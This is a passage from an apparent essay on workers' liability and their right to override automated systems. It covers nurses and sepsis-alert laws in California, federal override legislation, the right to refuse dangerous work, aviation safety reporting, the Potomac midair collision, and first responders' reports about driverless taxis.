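Sometimes the nearest human does deserve blame. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her main task was to take over if necessary, but she was looking down, and police found that her phone had been streaming a television programme. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

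The US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the immediate cause, but it also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its test drivers. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible, but that did not make Uber less responsible, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided.

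A useful test, popularised by the psychologist James Reason, is whether another worker with the same training, information and workload would probably have made the same mistake. If so, punishing the worker is unfair and will not prevent the next mistake. Operators at an Ohio plant had earlier made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island, which suggests that many others would have too. A worker deserves blame more clearly when she had a signal, enough time, the skill, a working control and permission to act, and still did nothing.

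In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, a union president calls nurses "the last line of defense" for patients. The phrase is good for morale, but a hospital can use it in a legal dispute to argue that the nurse should have caught the software's mistake.

### What AB 2575 would have changed

Ortega's bill, AB 2575, was California's attempt to deal with the double bind. The nurses' union and the state labour federation sponsored it. An early statement from Ortega, reproduced by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), said that health workers should not be "held liable for any AI errors" when they used their professional judgement to follow or override a system. The text that reached the governor in September 2026, published by CalMatters (2026), was much narrower.

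It contained no disclosure requirement. Earlier versions would have let staff ask for a list of the hospital's clinical decision support systems (software that recommends or ranks actions in patient care), with each system's intended patients, known risks and test results. The Senate deleted these provisions on 28 August. Legislators had already weakened them so that officials would check only whether a hospital had supplied the information, not whether it was accurate.

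The final text also did not expressly permit workers to override an output. The spring version would have required hospitals to tell staff that they could do so when they judged it appropriate for the patient. The final text kept only a declaration of state policy that workers giving direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement.

The bill's main protection was a ban on retaliation. An employer could not punish a worker "based solely on" her override of an output or her reliance on one. Protecting both was sensible, since a nurse protected only when she overrides would have a reason to override correct alerts. Workers still had to meet the normal standard of care, stay within the limits of their licences and follow the hospital's written procedures, except any that required them to accept an output. Without that exception, a hospital could have got round the ban by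 requiring deference in a protocol.

That exception would probably have covered Hart if the hospital's protocol required fluid whenever the software flagged a patient, but it might not have if the protocol required fluid for any patient with suspected sepsis, whether or not the software had flagged them. The bill also applied only to AI, so it might not have covered a simple alert based on fixed limits for blood pressure and breathing.

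The last clause of AB 2575 would have stopped developers and deployers from arguing in lawsuits that a health worker's failure to override the software was a *superseding cause*. A superseding cause is a later event unexpected enough that a court may release from liability the person who carelessly caused the danger.

Suppose a faulty output harms a patient, and a jury finds the developer 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the nurse 20%. Under the bill, the developer could have argued that the nurse deserved a larger share, but not that her mistake cleared it of all responsibility. It could also have presented evidence of the warnings it gave the hospital. The clause might have changed few verdicts, because courts don't usually treat foreseeable carelessness as a superseding cause, and developers can foresee that busy nurses will miss some errors.

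The clause also would not have stopped a patient from suing the nurse. Her hospital would usually pay damages for her negligence at work, but she could still have to testify and defend her licence. An early draft had declared that workers should not be penalised for relying in good faith on technology their employer had chosen, but legislators removed that too.

### Hospitals' objections and the veto

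The bill's supporters argued that hospitals make nurses rely on software the nurses did not choose, then leave them to face the consequences when it fails. Opponents included the California Hospital Association, Kaiser Permanente, the University of California and the state's main association of doctors. They argued that the bill would create a protected class of workers whom hospitals could not discipline even when an override harmed a patient. A hospital association spokesman told Capitol Weekly that such a clinician would be "insulated from remedial actions".

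This was a serious worry about a loosely written ban, but it overstated what the final text did. A hospital could still discipline a nurse whose care fell below the professional standard, whether or not software was involved. Technology companies similarly complained that the liability clause made developers responsible for clinicians' mistakes. This objection was also weak, because the bill expressly let developers present evidence that other people were at fault.

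Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. In his veto message, reproduced by CalMatters, he objected that the word "solely" set a higher standard than other retaliation laws, which forbid punishing someone for a protected act. He was right, because a hospital that punished a nurse for an override could also have cited a late record or an untidy uniform, and the nurse would have had to show that these played no part. The word was probably added to reassure employers. It entered the bill in the spring, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences noted in May.

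His more important objection was that California's Labor Commissioner, who would have enforced the ban, would end up "adjudicating the standard of care for patients" without any medical expertise. The bill was written to avoid this. It required the commissioner to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met her professional duties. An official can often do that without medical knowledge, for example by checking whether the hospital suspends other nurses for the same lapse. But if a hospital insists that the override itself was incompetent, someone has to judge whether that is true or an excuse. Newsom was right that the commissioner lacked the expertise to judge this, though the commissioner could have asked outside clinicians for an opinion.

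Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that the message does not discuss the liability clause he rejected, so nobody can tell whether he would have signed that clause on its own.

### What AB 1979 secures

*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pressed for, including AB 1979. According to the bill's official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals and clinics must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when software informs a patient's care. They also can't let AI perform on its own any clinical function that legally requires a licence.

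A hospital would find it hard to reconcile this law with a rule that nurses must always obey an alert, but the law is much less help to a nurse whom the hospital punishes for disagreeing with one. The digest mentions no ban on retaliation. It says the law gives medical boards authority over doctors who break the rules, and lets licensing boards seek court orders where the violation amounts to practising without a licence. Neither power covers a hospital that lets a nurse override an alert and then gives her the worst shifts for a month.

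The law might still help her in court. California lets employees sue if their employer fires them for a reason that violates a fundamental public policy, and a lawyer could argue that AB 1979 establishes one. She would have to lose her job first, though, and then pay a lawyer or find one willing to wait for payment.

Hospitals' reactions suggest that they saw the two bills differently. In May, Farouk (2026), writing for the hospital association in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, urged legislators to vote against the bill unless they amended it. One version would have prohibited clinical decisions based solely on software. By July that ban was gone, and the version described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) required only reasonable steps to protect professional judgement. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) records that the association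 ended up neutral.

### The federal Right to Override Act

In October 2025, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a stronger bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Right to Override Act*. It would require health employers to let professionals override AI promptly when they judge it appropriate for the patient. Employers would have to train staff to override the software and set up a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, to review it every quarter. They could not share data on how often a particular clinician overrides the software, except in certain cases such as malpractice suits. A hospital could still count overrides across a whole ward to find bad alerts.

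The ban on punishment would cover poor evaluations and worse schedules as well as dismissal. Claims would follow the rules of proof that protect airline whistleblowers. A nurse would only have to show that her override contributed to the punishment. The employer would lose unless it had clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. She could also sue in federal court and ask for her job back while the case continued.

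One weakness is that the bill's ban on punishment protects workers who override an output but not those who rely on one. A nurse who followed a bad alert in good faith would have to find protection elsewhere. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The right to refuse dangerous work

Workers had a right to refuse some orders long before hospitals bought AI. At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance workers sometimes had to stand on a wire screen high above the floor to remove fallen parts. In June 1974 a worker fell through it and died. Twelve days later, two colleagues refused an order to go onto the screen. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

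In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a regulation protecting workers who refuse dangerous tasks. A worker may refuse a task if she reasonably and in good faith fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and has too little time to get an inspector. Where possible, she must first ask her employer to remove the danger. If the employer punishes her for refusing, she has 30 days to complain to the federal safety agency.

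Under this test, her belief can be wrong as long as it is reasonable. If she refuses to cross a screen that later proves sound, she is still protected, provided a sensible person with the same information would also have refused. The court accepted that anyone who relies on the rule takes a risk, because a judge may later find her fear unreasonable.

The International Labour Organization's Convention 155, adopted in 1981, similarly protects workers who leave a situation they have good reason to believe presents "an imminent and serious danger". They must report the danger to their supervisor immediately, and the employer can't order them back while it continues.

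British law goes further and can protect workers who refuse to endanger other people. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers someone who takes appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat. An appeal tribunal held that "other persons" included the public, so the law could protect him even though the danger was to customers. A nurse who refuses to give a dangerous dose is in much the same position. The American regulation covers dangers to workers, so it would not help her.

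The word "imminent" excludes most of what hurts a picker. In the invented warehouse with 8.85 non-severe injuries per 100 workers a year, someone who works 230 shifts a year has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of such an injury on any one shift. No tribunal would call that an imminent danger, so she can never reasonably refuse to start a particular shift. Yet if the rate stays the same, she has about a 60% chance of at least one such injury in ten years.

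Refusing as a group can work better against slow harms. In 1959 seven machinists in Baltimore walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, and their employer fired them. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled the firing illegal, although the men had no union and had made no specific demand. The Court held that it did not matter whether walking out was reasonable. American pickers who stop work together over a target therefore don't have to prove an imminent danger. They may lose this protection if their union has agreed not to strike, and an employer can often hire permanent replacements for strikers.

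The officer in the junction has too little time for a formal refusal. Waymo can't discipline her, but she could face blame if, say, she drives a stalled taxi out of the road and hits a cyclist. The company would have the recordings of what the car did beforehand, and she would need them to defend herself. Any law that gives first responders the power to move a car should also give them prompt access to those recordings and protect them from personal liability unless they were grossly careless.

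### Refusing a task without abandoning a patient

A maintenance worker who refuses to step onto a screen can wait in the canteen, but a nurse who refuses to give fluid still has a patient who may be dying. The American Nurses Association's code of ethics lets nurses refuse to take part in some kinds of care, but requires them to keep the patient safe and stay until others can take over. Canada's federal labour code doesn't let an employee refuse dangerous work if refusing would directly endanger someone else.

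A nurse may refuse a task but may not abandon the patient. If she withholds the fluid, she should stay, keep checking his blood pressure, call a doctor, say what she hasn't done and why, and call someone more senior if nobody comes. The hospital must make sure that somebody answers, because a right to refuse is of little use at three in the morning if the only doctor on duty is in an operating theatre.

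A nurse who knows that a dose is dangerous and gives it anyway, on the instruction of a supervisor or an automated system, is still responsible for harming the patient. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that raising the alarm about care that could hurt a patient is part of a nurse's licensed role. A hospital that punishes a nurse for raising the alarm is therefore punishing her for doing her job.

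### One dispute under four rules

In a hypothetical case, a sepsis alert flags a man with heart failure, and the protocol calls for 2.1 litres of fluid. The nurse hears crackling in his lungs, a sign that they may already contain too much fluid. She withholds the infusion, calls the doctor and records her reasons. The doctor takes 50 minutes to arrive, and the nurse does not call again. He orders the fluid. The patient does have sepsis and spends a week in intensive care. The hospital suspends the nurse for two weeks without pay, citing the override and three late records. Two colleagues who also had late records that month get only a reminder.

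| Rule | What she must show | How the hospital can answer | Who decides | If she was sincere but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | The override was the only reason for the suspension | The late records or poor care also played a part | The Labor Commissioner | Safe if her care met the professional standard |
| Right to Override Act (proposed) | The override contributed | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have suspended her anyway | The Labor Department or a federal court | Safe if she judged it right for the patient and stayed within her professional role |
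| British law | She reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent, and took appropriate steps | She was so negligent that a reasonable employer might have done the same | An employment tribunal | Safe if her belief and her actions were reasonable |
| American right to refuse dangerous work | She reasonably feared death or serious injury to herself | The danger was to the patient | The Labor Department, then a court | No protection |

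Under AB 2575, she could easily lose because of three late records. Under the federal bill, she would probably win, since the hospital would struggle to explain why her colleagues got only a reminder. She would also have a good case in Britain, where the employer has to show why it acted. The tribunal would look at what she knew when she withheld the fluid, not at what the doctor discovered later.

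The federal bill has the fairest rule of proof, because the hospital knows why it suspended her and she can only guess. The hospital also has the software's logs. If it can't produce the patient's scores from that night, whoever decides the case should assume the scores would have supported her.

The British test handles sincerity better than the federal bill, which comes close to protecting any override that a professional honestly thinks is right. A nurse's honesty alone does not protect the patient enough, so her judgement should also have to be one that a competent nurse could have reached with the same information. To answer Newsom's objection, the Labor Commissioner could send the question of whether she met that standard to two nurses from other hospitals, chosen by the licensing board, and rule only on whether the employer retaliated.

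In this case they would probably find that holding the fluid was reasonable, even though it was wrong. The hospital could hardly call her doubts careless if its own notice to staff had warned that the software did not account for heart failure. Waiting 50 minutes to call again was a lapse, and some training would be a fair response. The hospital should also find out why the doctor took so long. A nurse who held the fluid and then went on her break without telling anyone would deserve the suspension.

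## What workers see and how their reports get lost

If the hospital suspended the nurse who held the fluid, it could also lose information. She knew that a doctor had taken 50 minutes to reach a patient who might be dying. Colleagues who saw her suspended would hesitate to report the next slow response, and the hospital would go on believing that its night cover worked.

### Work as planned and work as done

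Safety researchers distinguish *work as planned*, the job that managers and designers have in mind and write into procedures, from *work as done*, what people actually do to get through a shift. The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who popularized the distinction, calls the planned version "work as imagined". Planned and actual work always differ a little, because nobody can write a procedure for every torn label or absent colleague.

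Hospital barcode scanners show how much actual work can differ from the plan. A nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and then the medicine, so the software can check that they match. Ross Koppel and colleagues (2008) found 15 kinds of workaround in American hospitals. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes and scanned those instead. Nurses used workarounds because wristbands got soaked or chewed, batteries died and wireless connections dropped. But scanning a spare copy leaves the same log entry as scanning the wristband, so a manager reading the log would think the software had confirmed the patient's identity.

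Company records also tend to omit near misses. When a picker snatches her hand away from a robot arm, there is no injury to record, and the robot may log an ordinary cycle. Developers test for the conditions they expect, so their tests can leave out conditions a firefighter knows, such as a street with hoses across it and smoke at windscreen height.

Workers also know how much effort it takes to keep a system going. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals cope with missing supplies and broken equipment. The nurses nearly always fixed the immediate problem and carried on. They also tried to get the cause removed in fewer than one in ten cases. So the better workers are at patching a system, the more reliable it looks to the people who bought it. If a picker frees a jammed robot twice an hour, her manager sees only brief stops on the screen.

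### What workers miss

People can overlook things directly in front of them, even in their own field. Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths and added a picture of a gorilla to the last set. Twenty did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. A nurse preparing medicines could also miss a warning light she walks past every hour.

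The wording of a question can also change what people remember. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed students films of car crashes. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other guessed about 41 miles an hour, compared with 34 for those asked about cars that "hit" each other. In a second experiment, they asked other students the same two questions about a different film. A week later, 32% of those asked about "smashed" and 14% of those asked about "hit" remembered broken glass, though the film showed none. Workers may therefore describe an incident differently if the question on the report form is "What did the robot do wrong?" rather than "What happened?"

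A worker's viewpoint is also narrow. A nurse remembers the false alerts that interrupted her, but she may never hear about the patient on another ward whose life an alert saved. Workers may have an interest in the outcome, too. Someone who expects software to replace her has a reason to dwell on its faults, and a warehouse picker who propped open a safety gate to meet her target has a reason to keep quiet about the robot that came through it.

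These weaknesses affect some claims much more than others. A firefighter can reliably report that a driverless car rolled over his hose, but his account is poor evidence of why the software did it or whether such cars are more dangerous than human drivers across a whole city.

### From an event to a decision

Suppose a driverless taxi creeps towards a police officer who has signalled it to stop, and she jumps back. Her force has a form for collisions, but the car didn't hit her. She still has 40 minutes of traffic to direct, and by the end of her shift she has forgotten the car's number. She may also worry that her sergeant will ask why she was standing there. A nurse or warehouse picker often has more to fear from reporting a problem, because their own employer chose the system.

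If the officer writes a report anyway, a clerk may have to file it under the nearest heading, such as "traffic obstruction", which hides the software fault. The force then sends the report to the city's transport department, which may have no power over the taxi company. The company might just send thanks, or not reply at all, because nobody has required it to say what it found or changed.

Many harmful events in hospitals go unreported because staff don't think they need to report them. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. According to the hospitals' administrators, staff had not considered 62% of the events reportable. In another 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time.

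Losses compound from step to step. If a report must pass through five steps and seven in ten survive each one (an invented figure), only about 17 of every 100 events lead to a decision (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Making one step perfect, say with an excellent form, raises this only to 24. A hospital that buys a new reporting app and changes nothing else is unlikely to learn much more than before.

### Testimonial injustice and fair doubt

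A report can also reach the right person and fail because that person doesn't believe it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. Her best-known example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. The jury sends an innocent man to prison, and Fricker thinks its disbelief also insults him as a person who knows things and can tell them to others.

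A manager who takes an engineer's account of a faulty alert seriously but calls a nurse's identical account "anecdotal" may be doing something similar on a smaller scale. Fricker also describes a version in which prejudice keeps people from being asked at all. A developer who consults police chiefs but never the officers in the road could be an example, although he may just find chiefs easier to reach.

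Disregarding a worker's report is testimonial injustice only if prejudice is the reason. A manager who ignores every report because he has 400 unread emails may be negligent, but he isn't treating anyone as less credible than anyone else. A manager can also fairly discount a report if the worker was too far away to see, reliable recordings contradict her, or she has often been wrong about the same thing. To check for prejudice, he can ask whether he would doubt the report as much if it came from a senior colleague who had the same vantage point and the same stake in the answer.

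Fricker concentrates on people who get too little credit. The philosopher José Medina argues that giving one speaker too much credit can wrong another, because listeners often compare the two. This matters when an officer's memory conflicts with a company's log. Before siding with the log, a listener should find out whether it could have recorded what the officer saw, which the barcode log could not have done.

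### NASA's reporting system

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no established way to warn other pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating on 15 April 1976, and its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, traces the system to this crash.

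The FAA, the American aviation regulator, wanted the reports but could also punish the people who sent them. It recognised that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to receive the reports. The FAA still pays for the programme.

Suppose a pilot misreads her altimeter and flies 300 feet too low. She sends NASA a form describing what happened. Analysts there read it, may call her to clear up details, and then remove her name and anything else that would identify her. She gets a stamped slip proving that she filed. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. The FAA's rules also prohibit it from using these reports for enforcement.

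The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, such as from radar. It can then find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets certain conditions. Slides by NASA (2021) list several. She must have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence. The FAA gives up some penalties for honest mistakes in exchange for information it would otherwise rarely get.

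NASA retells selected reports in *CALLBACK*, so pilots and controllers can learn from one another and see that somebody read the reports. People seem to trust the arrangement, since NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

NASA doesn't verify the reports, as *ASRS Database Online* warns, so the database can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. NASA also can't require anyone to fix the hazards reported.

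The design could also work outside aviation. Its most important feature is that the people who receive reports don't work for the organisation that disciplines staff, but at a hospital's internal hotline they usually do. Britain's railways have a confidential service called CIRAS, which also takes reports from contractors' employees. It passes a concern to the company responsible without the worker's name, then sends her the company's reply. An agency picker or a traffic officer could use a similar service, because access wouldn't depend on who employs her.

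### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River beside Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the worst American air accident in more than 20 years. No autonomous system caused the collision, but it is relevant here because air traffic controllers had been warning about that stretch of the river for years, and good reporting systems did not prevent it.

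Helicopters followed a path along the east bank called Route 4, where they could fly no higher than 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported the board's finding that a group of controllers from the airport's tower had proposed moving Route 4 or removing that section of it after a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013. The incident that led to the group's formation had brought an aeroplane within 200 feet of a helicopter, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The group made further recommendations in later years. Members recalled that higher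 management never explained why it had not adopted them.

The controllers also made a smaller request, to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots would be more careful there. The FAA refused because hotspots "are associated with ground or surface movement", and this danger was in the air.

In 2023 the regional control centre also asked for a lower arrival rate, partly because the mix of aircraft had changed. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". Controllers coped by "making it work", often moving arrivals to runway 33 to create gaps between aircraft. This kept traffic flowing but put more airliners above Route 4.

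The FAA could have checked the controllers' warnings. Its policy is to prefer measurements to personal accounts, which is reasonable, but in this case the measurements supported the controllers. The table gives monthly averages for the area around the airport, though the periods vary and each source counted something different.

| Source | What it counted | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | 1.5 |
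| Radar tracks | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an aeroplane | 5.6 |
| Ground receivers | Collision-avoidance instructions to pilots | 15 |
| Automated risk detection | Aircraft within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The reports captured only a fraction of the encounters, but they pointed to a real danger. Investigators compiled much of the radar evidence after the crash, because the FAA had not been using it to track close encounters. The FAA did review 874 of the automated warnings between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the warnings as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period.

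Fear explains only part of the failure. Controllers and others filed 520 reports about the airport through a confidential programme between 2011 and 2023, and the tower's controllers told investigators they felt comfortable doing so. Elsewhere in the FAA, some staff feared retaliation. One safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. She then described harassment for resisting unsafe practices and said people had failed to report events they should have reported.

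The army brigade's pilots, by contrast, had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. They gave investigators no reasons, but the NTSB cites research in which pilots said they didn't report hazards because of the effort, the possible consequences and a belief that nothing would change. Some pilots may not have known there was anything to report. Three helicopter pilots wrongly assumed that the route's altitude limits kept them clear of airliners, and a helicopter that set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system often got no alert itself. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had been triggering these alerts.

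NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and includes the agency's "failure to act on recommendations" to reduce the risk. The board also faulted the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the airliner and an overloaded tower team for not issuing safety alerts. Limits in the alerting equipment contributed. The airliner's crew got a warning of nearby traffic but no instruction to climb, because the system withholds such instructions close to the ground.

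The FAA could have compared the controllers' suggestion with its own radar data and told them what it found. Managers everywhere reasonably reject some of the changes controllers suggest, and moving a route used by police and medical helicopters has drawbacks. It is also easy to overrate a warning once it has come true. After the crash, the FAA took about six weeks to remove that section of Route 4 from its charts. The NTSB has since recommended a public database of close encounters, prompt notice to everyone involved in one, and an independent review of the safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organisation.

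### Firefighters, police and driverless taxis

Unlike the controllers, who worked for the agency that could move the route, firefighters in San Francisco had to report failures by companies that did not employ them. In August 2023, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues spoke for the city's fire, police and transport departments before the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services (*CPUC Status Conference*, 2023). The fire department had about 50 written reports of interference from that year. Driverless cars had blocked engines on their way to emergencies, stopped outside fire stations, entered emergency scenes, and touched or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment.

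The city knew of almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began and thought these were probably a fraction of the total. Waymo and its rival Cruise did not disclose how often their cars had stopped unexpectedly or impeded first responders, and state regulators collected no data on the frequency or effects of these incidents. City officials also said that talking to a remote operator was a poor substitute for a hand signal, because an officer directing traffic can't safely leave the junction to discuss one car.

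Waymo's main reply was that it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco's police and fire departments. It said it had also used their feedback to develop features such as a code on the car that they could scan to contact the company quickly. City officials objected that the training did not address the current problems. They wanted the companies to pay for firefighters and police to help design and test improvements to the cars.

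Three days later the commission voted three to one to let both companies expand. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour and had previously worked for Cruise, acknowledged that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers. The lack of data was a fair reason not to treat 50 reports as proof that the cars were worse, but it was also a reason to require the data before letting the companies expand, as the city had asked. Cruise lost its permit to operate driverless cars in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

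Responders' experience did influence some of Waymo's later work. Waymo (2024) announced that an outside assessor had found its first-responder programme consistent with industry standards, and that research with San Francisco's emergency officials had led to several new capabilities. But that finding does not show how often Waymo's vehicles block fire engines.

Austin, Texas, started its own log of incidents involving driverless cars in 2023. By spring 2026 it held 248 reports of collisions, near misses, stalled cars and ignored police directions, according to The Austin Chronicle. The city does not verify the reports. Police Lieutenant William White told councillors that since July 2023 officers had noticed the cars "struggling with human traffic control" and obeying traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers. In October 2025 a Waymo car entered a fire scene, backed over a hose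 and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Texas law bars cities from regulating these cars, so Austin could do little with its log except pass on what it had learned.

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped and piled up at junctions. The city called the company 31 times. One ambulance was badly delayed, and the cars blocked fire trucks, including one on its way to the substation where the outage began, according to *Mid-Summer News*, a newsletter on autonomous vehicle safety. At a hearing in March, the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said police and firefighters were "becoming a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Landymore's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* quotes Waymo's reply that responders themselves had asked for the ability to move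 its cars, and that the company did not want this to be the usual solution. Both statements can be true, since a firefighter may want a way to move a stalled taxi and still resent having to use it.

The day before that hearing, a gunman killed three people in Austin, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo car blocking an ambulance. An officer drove the car into a garage within about 90 seconds of arriving, and the ambulance took another route. Officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay had no significant effect on patient care. A longer and more troublesome failure a few minutes later got less attention. Firefighters and police spent several minutes signalling to four or five Waymo cars at a junction while ambulances queued behind them, and the cars moved only after someone contacted the company's remote staff.

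No one from Waymo attended a council meeting about the shooting in April. The company told the Chronicle that it had already answered officials' questions and given them a "detailed and confidential overview" of what happened and what it planned to improve. Confidentiality may protect legitimate secrets, but it also makes it harder for a firefighter who was at the junction to check the explanation against what he saw. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas has since begun requiring driverless fleets to have state authorisation and emergency response plans.

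Emergency officials also met federal regulators in 2026. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarizes WIRED's report of what they said. Officials from Austin and San Francisco said that the cars' behavior and the company's handling of emergencies had both improved at first and then got worse. They were well placed to notice such a change, but Waymo was adding cars and cities, so they would have met more failures even if each car had improved somewhat.

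### The federal letter and what followed

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, wrote an open letter to developers of driverless cars. He described "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had documented cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called the cars' inability to detect and handle such situations a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

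In safety engineering, a functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in what a system was designed to do or is able to do, even when no part has broken. For example, a car has a functional insufficiency if its sensors all work but its software can't interpret an officer's raised palm. Using this term for the problems responders report means treating their complaints as evidence of a weakness in the design, which is much harder for a company to dismiss as bad luck than a single odd event.

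Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) notes that the letter named no company or specific incident, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) states outright that it was aimed at Waymo. Morrison promised meetings with developers by the end of the month and threatened enforcement, but he set no deadline for a solution and did not say how the agency would measure one.

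Waymo had already tried some changes for San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, including a company contact who worked directly with the city, but *Mid-Summer News* reports that problems continued. On 30 July NHTSA announced work on a national performance standard for driverless cars, with a three-year, $5 million research partnership. At the same time, it allowed Amazon's driverless-taxi company, Zoox, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel, so an officer could not drive one into a garage as the officer in Austin did.

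Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that it is still unclear what the national standard will require and when. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* argues that the experience of cities where the cars already operate should shape the rules. California's 2026 rules on emergency phone lines and clearing areas reflect complaints like San Francisco's.

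Reports since the letter are mixed. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars in 15 American cities still encountering situations they were not prepared to handle. By October, *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) found that Waymo's overall safety record was improving, with caveats. Most incidents in which a car blocks a fire engine never appear in crash figures, so a company's crash record can improve while its cars still obstruct firefighters.

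The clearest result so far is Waymo's November recall over police hand signals, about 40 months after Austin's officers had noticed trouble with them. The recall followed a collision, so it is hard to tell how much the officers' reports contributed. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have published regular figures on how often the cars ignore an officer or block an ambulance. Those figures would show whether the recall's update worked.

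## Weighing workers' reports in a safety assessment

Until somebody publishes such figures, regulators have to judge driverless cars partly from what police officers and firefighters tell them. Hospitals are in a similar position with nurses' complaints about alerts. A report from one junction or one ward can settle some questions but is nearly useless for others.

### How a safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. They are now central to international rules for driverless cars, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and keep monitoring after deployment.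 NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) records that the United States voted in favour. The vote does not bind American companies unless regulators write the rules into national law.

A safety case has three main parts: a claim, an argument for it, and evidence. The developer should also state its assumptions and the limits on use. An invented case for police hand signals might look like this:

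| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A car that an officer has stopped stays stopped until she waves it on, even if something blocks its view of her |
| Argument | The software stores her last signal, and if the cameras lose her, the car waits and alerts a remote operator |
| Evidence | 300 trials on a closed street without a failure, plus simulations |
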